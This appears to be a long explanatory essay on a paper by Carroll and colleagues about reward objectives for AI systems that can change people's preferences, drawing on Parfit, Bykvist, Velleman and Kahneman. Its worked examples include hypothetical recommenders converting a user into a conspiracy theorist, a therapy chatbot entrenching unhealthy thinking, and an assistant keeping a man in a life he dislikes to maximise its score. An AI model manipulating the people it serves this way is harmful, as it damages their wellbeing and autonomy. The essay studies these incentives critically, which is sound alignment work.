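Initial reward and privileged reward pass the test because each uses the same standpoint for every plan. Myopic reward also passes, since it only compares actions from the standpoint the person has when the system acts. Final reward fails whenever the planner can affect the person's final standpoint. In the three-step example, final reward is highest for a plan that does nothing twice and then influences the person at the last step. She ends in θ_Δ and scores the three steps at 25, 25 and 20, for a total of 70, compared with a total of 15 if the system had left her alone. This plan, too, is worse than constant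 inaction from both standpoints. Scoring each trajectory from a single standpoint therefore still involves comparisons between standpoints if different trajectories are scored from different ones.

### If the numbers are right

Carroll and colleagues consider how a committed defender of real-time reward might reply. If the scores are correct, the defender says, then turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist must be right. His later satisfaction is real and large, and we may be reluctant only because we don't believe the scores.

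This reply has some force in the example where the standpoints agree. Suppose the person has been in low spirits for months, and the influence is a daily dose of an unpleasant medicine that lifts her mood the next day. Whatever her mood, she scores skipping the dose 5 points higher than taking it. But her whole day, dose included, is 20 points better when her mood is good. Most people would advise her to take the medicine. Here her scores agree only because they leave out the medicine's main benefit. In this notation, the scores she gives while her mood is low can't reflect how much better she would feel on a day when it is good.

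Carroll and colleagues reply that her reward functions should already reflect such comparisons. If she thinks the better mood is worth the dose, her scores should favour the dose. This is a reasonable requirement, but her reward functions cannot meet it in this example because the world has only one state, which cannot record her mood.

Which side is right depends on what the scores measure. If they measure how good each day is for her, the defender has a good case for the medicine. If they are her considered verdicts on what the system does, it is hard to see what could justify overruling her when she gives the same verdict in both frames of mind. But then it is also unclear what quantity the extra 20 points represent.

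In practice, the planner has to learn the scores from her choices or ratings. The most common model of choice in reward learning, as this field is called, is the Bradley–Terry model, also known as Boltzmann rationality. In a given frame of mind θ, it takes the probability that someone chooses A over B to be

$$P_\theta(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_\theta(A) - R_\theta(B))}}$$

The model's predictions depend only on the difference between the two scores. In the example that difference is 5 under both θ₀ and θ_Δ, so the model predicts the same choices in both frames of mind. A learner can't detect the 20 points that determine what the system does to her, however long it watches her choose between the two options.

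Choices carry some information about the size of the differences in reward, but that information is hard to compare across time. The learner infers a larger difference when someone chooses more consistently, so if she became more decisive without caring more, it would wrongly infer that she cared more. Ratings also give the learner a zero point, but someone who starts giving 25s where she used to give 5s may have become happier or just more generous with her ratings.

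Carroll and colleagues also think the model is clearly wrong about people, who choose with biases and incomplete information. An unskilled chess player's moves, taken at face value, suggest that he is trying to lose. They accept additivity for their paper and try to stay neutral on comparability, but they argue that even someone who accepts comparability needs learned scores accurate enough to trust across different frames of mind. They refer readers to Niko Kolodny's 2022 lecture *AI Safety and Preference Change* for philosophical arguments against real-time reward that don't depend on the incentives it creates.

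### Scores as votes

Someone might instead object that Bob's original scores are too mild. If he dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist and the service will run for years, perhaps a single −100 understates the loss, and the penalty should grow with how long the service runs. Carroll and colleagues reply that this amounts to letting Bob choose his score strategically, in response to the scores he would give as a conspiracy theorist. If that is allowed, Bob must also be allowed to do it after his conversion.

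Over ten steps, inaction earns 100 and constant influence earns 800. To prevent his conversion, Bob has to lower his score for influence from −100 to −801, which brings the total down to 99. As a conspiracy theorist, he can respond by raising his score for influence from 100 to 200, which brings the total up to 999. The earlier Bob then has to lower his to −1,701. Neither Bob has a reason to stop, so the scores diverge and no longer measure how strongly he feels.

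Limiting scores to between −100 and 100 would end the contest. If the earlier Bob raises his score for being left alone from 10 to 100, inaction earns 100 at every step, the most any plan could earn. Any plan that converts him includes a step at −100, so the system leaves him alone at every horizon. But Diana can do the same while she is tired, and her trainer will then never get her off the couch. Under the limit, the frame of mind that comes first decides the outcome if it is content with things as they are, no matter how much the person cares in either frame of mind.

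### Looking for a common scale

People seem to compare their satisfaction across changes in their values. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) describes Aneri, who is choosing between training as a police officer and working as a conservation officer. She currently values conformity a little more than self-direction. The conservation job leaves some room for self-direction and the police job leaves very little, so with her present values she would find police work frustrating. But she expects police training to make her value conformity more. Pettigrew supposes that police work would then fit her new values very slightly better than conservation work fits her present ones.

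The phrase "very slightly better" compares a fit with one set of values to a fit with another. Without a common scale, Aneri cannot say which job fits better, let alone by how much. Pettigrew needs such comparisons too, because he combines the utilities of a person's different selves in a weighted average. His chapter on the problem covers methods including the Zero-One Rule, empathetic preferences, and solutions that use fixed points or intervals.

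A zero–one rule rescales the scores from each standpoint so that the worst option gets 0 and the best gets 1. This removes the constants that caused the problem above. In the example where the standpoints agree, doing nothing now scores 1 and influence scores 0 in both rows, so constant inaction maximizes real-time reward, as it should if we respect the agreement. For Bob, inaction earns H and constant influence earns H − 1, so the system never converts him.

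However, the rule gets this result too easily. If a person's favourite action leaves her preferences unchanged, she already earns 1 at every step, and no change in her could earn more. So the medicine that lifts the low-spirited woman's mood can never be worth taking. The rule also treats her as having as much at stake when she barely cares what happens as when she cares desperately.

We can avoid this problem by using fixed points. Suppose there are two outcomes, perhaps a bad toothache and a good night's sleep, that each have the same value to Bob whether or not he believes in conspiracies. If we give each outcome the same number in both frames of mind, we fix the zero and the unit of the scale and can measure everything else against them. But Bob's choices can't confirm that these values stayed the same, for the same reason that they can't reveal the missing 20 points, so the common scale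 depends on an assumption about which of his values the conversion left unchanged.

A weaker assumption is that the gap between two outcomes is equally large from both standpoints. This fixes the unit of the scores, but a constant could still be added to all of one self's scores. In a weighted average over a fixed set of selves with fixed weights, the constant doesn't matter because it shifts every option equally. With real-time reward, it can change how the options rank, because the planner's choice affects which selves there will be and how long each lasts.

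Another way to compare the two rows is to use empathetic preferences, which are preferences between being in one situation with one set of tastes and being in another situation with another set. We could ask Bob whether he would rather be a conspiracy theorist with his videos or an ordinary viewer without them, and use his answer to place the rows on one scale. But his answer may depend on his tastes when we ask. Before his conversion he may well prefer to remain ordinary, and afterwards he may prefer the videos. To choose between the resulting scales, we would have to settle whose standpoint counts, which is the problem that real-time reward seemed to avoid.

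### Whether a life is the sum of its moments

Even with a perfect common scale, adding up the scores might be the wrong way to value a life, because a sum ignores order. A life that goes from 2 to 5 to 8 in its three stages has the same total, 15, as one that goes from 8 to 5 to 2. In *Well-Being and Time* (1991), the philosopher J. David Velleman compares two such lives. One begins in deprivation and gradually improves through struggles and setbacks, while the other begins happily and gets worse. Many people think the improving life is better, even if its good and bad times exactly match those of the other. Taking an average wouldn't help, because it also ignores order.

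Velleman's explanation is that how well someone is doing at a moment depends on what is true of her at that time, while the value of a longer period depends on how its events fit together, as in a story. Two of his examples have good and bad times in the same order, with ten years of marital strife followed by years of contentment. In one, the person comes to regard the bad years as a dead loss, and in the other, as the foundation of her happiness. The bad years were equally bad at the time, but Velleman thinks the second life is better because in it they led to her later happiness.

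*Welfare over Time and the Case for Holism* (2012) raises a similar objection to theories that build well-being out of episodes in which someone satisfies a desire, achieves an aim or realises a value. Most such theories add up the episodes to get the value of a life, and the article argues that the results are not always plausible. The objection therefore applies to simple concurrentism combined with a sum over time, which is the most natural philosophical basis for real-time reward.

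Defenders of summation can reply that Velleman's view of what makes a moment good is too narrow. *A new well-being atomism* defends the claim that the value of a life for the person who lives it depends solely on the value of each of its moments, and its account of momentary well-being is broad enough to include what critics say such views omit. One way to broaden the account is to let a moment's value depend on what came before it. A contented year that redeems ten years of strife might then be better than one that merely follows them, even if the two feel the same. If so, the redeemed marriage has a higher total, and defenders can keep summation.

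This defence seems to me less useful to a designer than to a philosopher, because it makes the value of a moment harder to observe. If the value of this evening depends on the past ten years, both the state and the signal the system learns from have to record those years. Clicks or watch time collected that evening may contain no information about which past events the evening made worthwhile.

Initial and final reward, as Carroll and colleagues define them, are also sums over steps, so Velleman's objection applies to them too. But each uses one standpoint to score the whole trajectory, so a designer could replace the sum with a judgement of the trajectory as a whole from that standpoint. Real-time reward has no obvious equivalent, because it uses each standpoint to score only the steps at which that standpoint is held.

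Carroll and colleagues point out that rewriting an objective as an ordinary MDP offers a technical way round additivity. If the state includes the whole history, every step can have a reward of 0 except the last, whose reward is the value of the entire trajectory. Any pattern of value can then be written as a sum. If we do this with real-time reward, however, we score everything before the last step by the parameterisation the person has at that step, and the earlier standpoints no longer count.

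## Scoring the whole sequence by the preferences held at the start

Real-time reward favours converting Bob because the converted Bob scores the later steps. Initial reward removes that incentive by scoring every step with θ₀, the parameterisation the person has when the plan begins:

$$U_{IR}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

A planner cannot raise this sum by making the person easier to please, because the preferences she acquires along the way are never used for scoring. The appeal, as Carroll and colleagues describe it, is that an objective that completely ignores changes in someone's reward function should create no incentive to cause them. This works for Bob when he starts in θ_natural, as he did when first introduced, and the system leaves him alone at every horizon.

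Developers may also end up with this objective without choosing it. They often learn a reward function from people's feedback and then train an AI system to maximise it. Carroll and colleagues write that, on one interpretation, the learned function is R_θ₀, and the system keeps maximising it however much the person changes afterwards.

### Why the planner may still change her

The later preferences θ₁, θ₂ and so on appear in the transition function, though not in the sum. Suppose first that the person's preferences have no effect on the outside world, so that sₜ₊₁ depends only on sₜ and aₜ. The best policy under initial reward is then the solution to an ordinary MDP with the reward function R_θ₀, and the planner need not track θ. The policy may still change her preferences as a side effect of the actions that θ₀ favours.

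Usually, though, people act on their preferences, and what they do changes the world. A planner who wants the world to satisfy θ₀ therefore has a reason to give the person whatever preferences will lead her to bring that about. These may be the preferences she started with, which the planner then tries to preserve, or quite different ones.

### Lock-in

Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist at the start. Now θ₀ is θ_influenced, under which the videos score 100 and being left alone scores −100, so the best plan is to show him videos at every step. He would return to θ_natural immediately if the system did nothing, but the videos keep him a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues call this effect reward lock-in.

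The system would also keep him there under real-time reward, so the two objectives differ only if Bob gets out. Suppose he has a small chance of recovering on his own, and does so with two steps left. Under real-time reward, the system then leaves him alone, because inaction totals 20 and influence totals 0. Under initial reward, inaction totals −200 and influence totals 200, so the system converts him again. Initial reward gives no weight to his present objection, although he will have to watch the videos.

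A company can't avoid this by relearning Bob's reward function every month if the system has kept him in θ_influenced. He will say every month that he wants the videos, so the new reward function will match the old one.

The paper's example of a therapy chatbot is more realistic. The developers learn what a user, Charlie, values while he endorses some unhealthy patterns of thought, and they train the chatbot to maximise his long-term reward by those standards. We may then expect the chatbot to encourage these patterns, even if Charlie would have come to question them without it.

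In the soup-making game, lock-in can stop someone from discovering a new taste. The player starts at θ = 0, which means she enjoys delivering only plates. She wanders into the corner where the onions are, finds nothing that interests her, and sees that she could drop an onion into a pot on her way back with almost no effort. This would help the score, but it would also move θ to 1/2. She would then want to deliver more onions, which earn no bonus under θ₀. A robot that maximises initial reward therefore has a reason to block her way to the pot.

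### Derek becomes a poet

Initial reward can also lead a planner to change the preferences it is serving. The philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) writes in *Reasons and Persons* that when he was young, he most wanted to be a poet. Carroll and colleagues adapt the case. Their character, also called Derek, wants most to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it, though his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would dislike it.

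In the paper, Derek's dislike scores −10 at each step once he is a poet. The other numbers here are illustrative. Let the first step, in which the assistant either persuades him or leaves him alone, score 0, and let his original preferences score each later step as a poet at 10 and each step of his ordinary life at 0. If the assistant persuades him and then keeps encouraging him, the totals over H steps are

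$$U_{IR} = 10(H-1), \qquad U_{RT} = -10(H-1)$$

Over ten steps, making Derek a poet and keeping him one scores 90 by the preferences he began with and −90 by the preferences he has at each step. Leaving him alone scores 0 by both. The first option is therefore better under initial reward.

There is no limit to how bad this can be for him. If he hated the poet's life at −1,000 a step, his initial reward would still be 90, but his real-time reward would be −9,000. Carroll and colleagues have doubts about real-time reward as a standard, but they think this result matters because it seems wrong for a system to keep someone constantly unhappy for the sake of a goal he no longer has.

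Another of their examples, which they admit is less plausible, shows how a planner might deliberately bring about preferences other than θ₀. A man wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so he drinks only one. His assistant can get him to drink two by making him so anxious about dehydration that he aims for three. He then drinks as much as he originally wanted, but he is still one unit short of what he now wants, and he worries more.

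The man with the water never wanted to be anxious, so a defender of initial reward could say that the planner left something out of his original scores. That reply is less convincing for Derek, who knew that poetry might not make him happy and wanted it anyway, so his unhappiness alone doesn't show that the assistant misread him. Whether the assistant served him well depends on whether an ambition should still count after the person has lost it.

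### Whether past desires give reasons

Parfit first sets aside desires that are conditional on their own persistence. If I want to swim when the moon rises, I probably want to do so only if I still feel like it by then. Once such a desire has gone, nobody has a reason to fulfil it. Other desires have no such condition. On a train I might meet a stranger who tells me about her ambitions, and come to want very much for her to succeed. My desire doesn't depend on my still caring when she succeeds, since I know I will probably have forgotten her by then.

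R_θ₀ does not depend on what the swimmer will want when the moon comes up, so maximizing initial reward may result in her swimming against her wishes at the time and against what she meant at the start. Recording her later preferences in the state would solve the problem for her, but not for Derek, because his ambition was unconditional.

Parfit also separates desires that rest on ideals, or on judgements about what is worthwhile, from desires that do not. Someone who gives up an ideal usually thinks it was mistaken, and so has a reason to disregard the desires that came from it. Bricker's man, who came to despise the goals of his youth, could dismiss his old desires on these grounds. But in Parfit's example, the man's wish to be a poet fades without his coming to think that poetry is less worthwhile, and the wish was never conditional on his continuing to have it. Parfit expects most of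 us to say that the old wish gives him no reason to try to be a poet now.

Parfit uses this answer against the self-interest theory, on which the rational thing to do is whatever makes one's life as a whole go best. If a life goes well to the extent that its desires are fulfilled, and it makes no difference when a desire occurs, then past desires should count as much as future ones. A self-interest theorist who dismisses the old wish because Parfit no longer has it must explain why wishes Parfit does not yet have should count. According to the rival present-aim theory, a person's reasons depend on what he wants or values when he acts.

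At step 0, the present-aim theory appears to support initial reward, because θ₀ describes the person's present preferences. By step 1 those preferences are past, and the theory supports whatever scores best under θ₁. So someone who wants to score the whole trajectory by θ₀ needs the stronger claim that a desire keeps its authority after the person has lost it.

Dorsey accepts a version of this claim for long-term projects. Viganò (2023), in *Moral Choices for Our Future Selves*, explains that on Dorsey's theory, completing a project benefits the earlier self who valued it, even if the person has since stopped caring. Prudence can therefore require people to finish projects they have repudiated, if the benefits to their past and future selves outweigh the harm to their present selves. Viganò objects that this is demanding and risks alienating people from their current projects. Dorsey replies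 that a demanding theory of prudence can still be true, that people can have good reasons to do what prudence forbids, and that current projects have their own importance, which can outweigh prudential considerations.

Even on Dorsey's view, Derek's assistant would have to weigh what the young Derek gains against what the older Derek loses. Initial reward leaves out the older Derek's loss, so it would be the right objective only if the young Derek's gain always outweighed that loss, which Dorsey doesn't claim.

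### The Russian nobleman

Parfit's best-known example of conflict between earlier and later preferences makes a stronger case for the earlier ones. A young Russian will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her to. He says that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of the man who remains as a corrupted later self.

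Suppose he does change his mind in middle age and asks her to revoke the document. Ordinarily the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. But she may feel that she made her promise to the young man she married, and that her middle-aged husband is a different person who can't release her from it. On that view, she would betray the young man by doing what her husband asks.

This fits Parfit's view of personal identity, which holds that what matters is how strongly someone is connected to his later self through memories, intentions, beliefs and desires. These connections can weaken over a lifetime, making it more natural to talk about successive selves. As Viganò reads him, Parfit also holds that if the connection is too weak and the values have changed, nobody can force the later self to pursue the earlier self's commitments. This is consistent with the story because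 the wife is keeping a promise of her own. A weaker connection to his younger self makes her husband less bound by that self's commitments, but also less able to speak for him.

If the wife is the planner, she follows initial reward by refusing. Two features of the case make her refusal easier to accept than the encouragement from Derek's assistant. The young man asked to be bound, like Ulysses when he had his crew tie him to the mast, whereas Derek asked for nothing. Her refusal also benefits the peasants. Suppose instead that the young man is a reactionary who fears becoming generous and makes his wife promise never to let him give away an acre. The structure is the same, but far fewer people would want her to refuse when he changes his mind. Some of the young socialist's authority evidently comes from what he wanted rather than from his having wanted it first.

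Viganò objects more generally to letting the first self decide. She argues that earlier selves have power over later ones only because time and causation run in one direction, which does not make the earlier selves' principles worth more. In her view, the present self must preserve whatever the later self will need to pursue any set of principles, including health, education, an income and basic rights. A girl who wants to be a professional athlete may train for it, but she should also get an education that would let her do something else. The later self is free to drop plans she no longer shares. Viganò accepts that other moral considerations can override these requirements, and the peasants' claim to the land might be one.

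Her proposal has a practical advantage, since the girl doesn't need to know what she will want at thirty. But it only rules out some plans and doesn't score the rest. Many plans would leave the girl's future open, and she would still need some standpoint from which to choose among them.

### How you feel about a life while leading it

In these cases the person's old preferences conflict with the ones she has now. Krister Bykvist has asked what someone should do when she knows beforehand that her choice will determine her preferences. His harmony view, from a 2003 paper, gives past preferences very little independent weight. As Viganò reports it, a person's past preference about what happens now counts only if her present preferences support it. Derek's ambition would stop counting once he disliked being a poet.

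Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers a woman who is thinking of getting married. If she marries, she will prefer being unmarried, and if she stays unmarried, she will prefer being married. Whichever she chooses, she will wish she had chosen the other. We can illustrate this with invented numbers, where a positive score means that she wants the life in question and a negative score means that she is averse to it:

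| Her standpoint | Married life | Unmarried life |
|---|---:|---:|
| If she marries | **4** | 6 |
| If she stays unmarried | 9 | **−2** |

Bykvist argues that what the woman ought to do depends only on how she would feel about each life while leading it. This excludes the 9, which is how she feels about marriage while single, and the 6, which is how she feels about single life while married. The remaining values, in bold, are 4 for marriage and −2 for single life, so she should marry, even though she will then prefer to be single.

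If we treat Derek's two futures in the same way, we compare how he feels about being a poet when he is one (−10) with how he feels about his ordinary life while he leads it (0, in the illustrative numbers). On this comparison, the assistant should leave him alone. His high opinion of the poet's life doesn't count because he forms it without leading that life. This comparison resembles real-time reward, but Bykvist asks about the person's attitude to the life, which need not be a sum of attitudes to its moments. It also needs a common scale, as real-time reward does, because the 4 and the −2 come from different standpoints.

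The marriage case is a problem for desire theories in general. Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that we risk incoherence if we assume both that a person's preferences settle which of two lives is better for her and that her desires settle whether a life is good for her. With the invented numbers, this could happen if the woman marries. Married life is good for her, because she wants it while she has it, and unmarried life would have been bad for her, because she would have been averse to it. But she now prefers the unmarried life, so a life that would have been bad for her would be better for her than one that is good for her.

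In the 2007 paper on which Bykvist commented, Dennis McKerlie assumes that some values are objectively more important than others, so he does not rely on preferences alone. He adds that a valuable activity contributes to someone's well-being only to the extent that she responds to it positively, for instance by wanting or enjoying it. According to Viganò, he thinks a person who expects her values to change should ask which option achieves the more valuable goal, and then whether she will respond positively to the results when they come. Poetry might well be the more valuable goal for Derek, but he would not respond positively to the results, so becoming a poet would not maximise his well-being.

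Under McKerlie's second test, later preferences can rule out a plan's supposed benefits but don't determine what is valuable. The test would prevent the assistant from forcing poetry on Derek. It would also prevent a system from justifying converting Bob simply because he will enjoy the videos afterwards, unless watching them was valuable to begin with. However, somebody has to judge which goals are objectively valuable, and initial reward was attractive partly because it seemed to let the planner avoid that judgement.

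### How well people foresee their own change

A person's early preferences would be a better guide to her whole life if she formed them with a realistic idea of how she will change. *The End of History Illusion*, by Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson (2013), presents evidence that people lack such an idea, from six studies with more than 19,000 participants aged 18 to 68. In one study, participants took a personality test, then took it again as they would have answered ten years earlier or as they expected to answer ten years later. The researchers compared the changes that people of one age predicted with the changes that people a decade older reported.

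At every age, the predicted changes were smaller than the reported ones. Older participants reported and predicted less change in personality than younger ones, but the gap between prediction and report did not shrink with age. When the researchers repeated the procedure with ten basic values, the gap shrank with age but was still present in the oldest group.

Participants may have exaggerated how much they had changed, rather than underestimated how much they would change. To test this, the researchers asked about things people should remember well, such as their favourite music, favourite food and best friend, and found the same pattern. On average, participants would also pay $129 to see their current favourite band in ten years' time, but only $80 to see the band that had been their favourite ten years earlier.

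Critics point out that the studies compared different people of different ages, when the natural way to measure change is to follow the same people for a decade. They also doubt that people remember their earlier selves reliably. A more fundamental criticism is mathematical. Suppose someone is certain that her score on some trait will move by one point, but thinks it equally likely to go up or down. Her best single prediction is no change. If everyone reasons like this, the average predicted change is zero while each person's score changes by one point on average, up or down, yet nobody is under an illusion.

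This criticism fits the personality and value studies best. In the study of favourites, participants could say they expected a change without saying in which direction. Even there, someone who thinks each favourite has a 40 per cent chance of changing might sensibly answer "no" to every question, and then see two in five favourites change. The evidence that people's stated predictions leave out much of the change to come is therefore stronger than the evidence that people believe they have stopped changing.

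The omission matters for initial reward in either case. A planner learns R_θ₀ from what the person says or chooses at the start. A woman of twenty-five who rates retirement at sea highly may be picturing herself at sixty-five with the tastes she has today. Her rating then combines a preference with a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, a planner using initial reward will commit her to the boat for forty years. The planner could ask her separately how she would rate retirement at sea if she got seasick and preferred to garden. If she said she would no longer want the boat, her desire was always conditional on keeping her current tastes, and scoring the plan by her first rating would misrepresent even her initial preferences.

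## Scoring the whole sequence by the preferences held at the end

At twenty-five, the woman who wanted to spend her retirement at sea could only guess what it would be like. At sixty-five she knows. A planner who uses final reward goes by the older woman's opinion, and scores every step of the trajectory by θ_H, the parameterisation she has after the last step:

$$U_{FR}(\xi) = \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_H}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

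According to Carroll and colleagues, the motive for this approach is that people generally refine what they want over time, so they would evaluate a course of events best in retrospect. A student may find a statistics course tedious but be glad three years later that she took it. By then she has seen what it was good for, and she may also care about things that meant nothing to her at eighteen. Ratings she gave before or during the course would reflect neither change.

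Final reward has an advantage in the clickbait example. The user initially prefers clickbait to ordinary news, so under initial reward the recommender shows her clickbait at every step. Under real-time reward it shows her news until the last step and then clickbait. Under final reward it never shows her clickbait, provided that clickbait would permanently disillusion her and that a trusting user's score for news, n, is higher than d, the highest score a disillusioned user gives anything. Showing news at all H steps earns nH. If the recommender shows any clickbait, even on the last step, a disillusioned user scores the whole sequence, which then earns at most dH.

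### A plan that chooses its own judge

That recommender can only change preferences in ways that lower the final score, whereas Bob's can raise it. If the system leaves Bob alone for a single step, he ends in θ_natural and scores the step at 10. If it shows him conspiracy videos, he ends in θ_influenced and scores the step at 100. Scoring by final preferences therefore favors influence even at H = 1, where real-time reward gives it −100. At longer horizons, constant influence totals 100H and inaction 10H.

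Under real-time reward, the more strongly Bob objects, the longer the horizon needed for the system to convert him. Under final reward, his objection doesn't count, because the whole sequence is scored by the preferences he holds at the end. Even if Bob initially scored the videos at minus a million, the system would still convert him in one step. Carroll and colleagues call this a "carte blanche" for influence and consider final reward the most susceptible to it of the eight objectives they compare.

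When transitions are deterministic, we can split the planner's problem into two parts:

$$\max_{\pi} U_{FR} \;=\; \max_{\theta}\ \ \max_{\pi:\ \theta_H=\theta}\ \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$$

For each frame of mind in which the person could end up, the inner maximum finds the plan that scores highest by that frame of mind's standards, among the plans that lead to it. The outer maximum then takes the largest of these totals. This amounts to choosing a judge by how many points the judge will award, which is why final reward failed the earlier test of adding a constant to one row. If we subtract 91 from both of the scores Bob gives as a conspiracy theorist, inaction wins by 10 to 9 at H = 1.

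Past steps can count against converting Bob, since they are also scored by the preferences he holds at the end, but enough later steps can outweigh them. Suppose the total includes ten steps at which the system has already left Bob alone. As a conspiracy theorist, he would score each of them at −100. With twelve steps to go, converting him now would bring the total to −1,000 + 1,200 = 200, while leaving him alone would bring it to 220. With thirteen steps to go, the totals are 300 and 230, and the system converts him.

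Diana has the same numbers as Bob, so under final reward the first nudge gets her off the couch. Many people would count that in favour of final reward, but the objective doesn't distinguish her case from Bob's. It also doesn't distinguish a final view she reached by reflection from one the planner gave her to get a higher score.

### Derek's last step

Carroll and colleagues report that, under final reward, the optimal policy for the assistant of Derek, the reluctant poet, is to encourage him at every step except the last, and then do nothing. In the model, the assistant's encouragement makes Derek a poet, and if it stops, he goes back to his ordinary life and his old ambition.

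The illustrative numbers from the previous section show why. A step as a poet scores 10 by Derek's ambitious standards and −10 by his unhappy ones, and a step of ordinary life scores 0 by both. (Each score is for the life he is leading when the step begins.) Over ten steps, the totals are:

| Plan | Derek at the end | Initial reward | Real-time reward | Final reward |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Leave him alone | ambitious | 0 | 0 | 0 |
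| Encourage him at every step | unhappy poet | 90 | −90 | −90 |
| Encourage him at every step but the last | ambitious again | 90 | −90 | **90** |

Under the third plan, Derek spends nine of the ten steps as a poet and dislikes all nine. Then the assistant lets him turn back into the man who always wanted to write, and he now approves of those nine steps. The last action doesn't change the life he has already led, but it moves the total from −90 to 90.

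Where the planner stops counting therefore matters a great deal under final reward, because an extra step can change every score. Under real-time or initial reward, an extra step only adds another score and leaves the earlier ones as they were. At fifty, Bricker's man might be proud of his youth, and at seventy disgusted by it. The definition gives no reason to prefer the later judgment except that it comes later.

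This also makes final reward harder to optimise. Standard methods work backwards from the end, adding the reward for each step to the best total still available after it. With final reward, the reward for a step depends on a frame of mind the person hasn't reached yet. Carroll and colleagues think researchers could probably adapt the methods, but they doubt that anyone would want to use final reward as an objective. They do see something similar in the standard way of training language models on human feedback, which a later section examines.

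### Experienced and remembered utility

Even if nobody tries to influence a person, her judgment at the end may be a poor summary of what she went through. Psychologists have studied this by comparing what people report during an experience with what they report afterwards.

In *Back to Bentham?* (1997), Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin distinguish two main meanings of "utility". Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in someone's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad the outcome feels, which is how Jeremy Bentham used the word. People can report experienced utility as it happens (instant utility) or evaluate a past episode as a whole (remembered utility). The paper proposes a formal theory of an extended episode's total utility, which it derives from instant utility.

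The theory requires a measure of instant utility that captures everything relevant about how a moment feels. Among its axioms, separability and time neutrality do much of the work of turning these measurements into a sum. Separability means that what one part of an episode contributes doesn't depend on the other parts, so replacing a stretch with a better one always improves the whole. Given some technical conditions, we can then write the value of n moments with instant utilities u₁, …, uₙ as

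$$v_1(u_1) + v_2(u_2) + \dots + v_n(u_n)$$

where each moment may still have its own function. Time neutrality means that a moment counts the same whether it comes early or late, so all these functions are the same function, v. If adding a neutral moment changes nothing, v is 0 at the neutral point. For an experience that varies continuously over a time T, the sum becomes an integral:

$$U_{\text{total}} = \int_0^T v(u(t))\,dt$$

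The function v converts ratings into amounts that we can add. If one minute of pain at level 8 is as bad as two minutes at level 5, then v(8) must be twice v(5).

This total has the same form as real-time reward and needs the same common scale across moments. It is also open to Velleman's objection, since his claim that a later success can redeem an earlier struggle contradicts separability. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, nevertheless defends the integral as the way to evaluate an episode, and defines a person's objective happiness over a period as her average instant utility. He adds that a purely hedonic idea of instant utility would be too narrow for this purpose.

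The theory implies temporal monotonicity, meaning that adding painful moments to an episode makes it worse and adding pleasant ones makes it better. Fredrickson and Kahneman (1993) consider this rule as compelling as a principle of logic. They illustrate summation with a course of painful daily injections. If nine injections are worse than seven by exactly the pain of two, the suffering adds up. But they found that people's overall evaluations follow other rules.

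### The peak and the end

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993) describes an experiment by Varey and Kahneman in which participants evaluated someone else's discomfort from ratings made five minutes apart. They judged the series 2, 5, 8, 4 to be much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although the longer series only adds five minutes of discomfort. Adding up the ratings gives the opposite ranking, with 19 for the longer series and 15 for the shorter. Averaging the worst and last ratings matches the participants' ranking, with 6 for the longer series and 8 for the shorter.

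Across all the episodes in that experiment, the worst and last ratings together accounted for 94 per cent of the variance in participants' evaluations, and duration accounted for only another 3 per cent. Psychologists call these findings the peak-end rule and duration neglect. Fredrickson and Kahneman found the same pattern when people rated their own feelings during short, plotless films, which ranged from penguins at play to an amputation. Each film had two versions, one three times as long as the other, but length did not independently predict how people rated the film afterwards.

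Kahneman and colleagues then tested whether the pattern would lead people to choose more pain for themselves. Thirty-two male students at the University of California each held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In another trial, they held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for 30 more while the experimenter secretly warmed the water to about 15 °C. Half the students did the long trial first. All the students reported their discomfort continuously on a scale from 0 to 14, and at 60 seconds the averages were almost the same, 8.44 in the short trial and 8.34 in the long one. During the extra 30 seconds, average discomfort fell by 2.65 points but stayed well above zero.

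The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32, or 69 per cent, chose the long one. None would have done so if they had been trying to minimise their pain. The choice depended on whether the ending had felt better. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least 2 points, 17 chose the long trial, compared with 5 of the other 11. In a replication without the continuous ratings, 24 of 37 participants chose the long trial. Both samples are small, and the replication result alone would not be statistically significant by the usual two-sided test, but the two results agree closely, and in total 46 of 69 participants chose the long trial.

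Forgetting how long the trials lasted explains only some of this. Six students thought the long trial had been shorter and nine reported no difference, but the rest knew which was longer. Students' choices correlated only 0.16 with their judgements of duration, compared with 0.80 for their judgements of overall discomfort. The researchers conclude that people often have information about duration but fail to use it. They call choosing the long trial a mistake, because they doubt that a student offered a dry towel after 60 seconds would prefer to keep his hand in the water.

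They don't claim that duration never matters, or that only the peak and the end matter. People's evaluations also depend on whether things are getting better or worse, and how fast, and sometimes the beginning may dominate.

### Memories of colonoscopy

The pattern also holds for a medical procedure more painful than a cold hand. Redelmeier and Kahneman (1996) had patients report their pain during colonoscopy and later judge the total pain. These judgements correlated strongly with pain at its worst and with pain in the last three minutes. The procedures lasted from 4 to 69 minutes, yet patients did not remember the long ones as particularly bad. According to Kahneman and colleagues, the doctors and nurses who were present showed the same pattern when they judged a patient's discomfort, so it is not limited to remembering one's own pain.

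These are correlations, and a patient whose last minutes hurt less may have had an easier procedure in other ways. *Memories of colonoscopy* (Redelmeier and colleagues, 2003) addressed this with a randomised trial of 682 outpatients. For half of them, the doctor left the tip of the instrument in the rectum for a short time at the end. Patients then ranked the colonoscopy against seven other unpleasant experiences, with 8 as the worst. Those who had the longer procedure remembered it as slightly less unpleasant, giving it an average rank of 4.1, compared with 4.6 for the ordinary one (P = 0.002).

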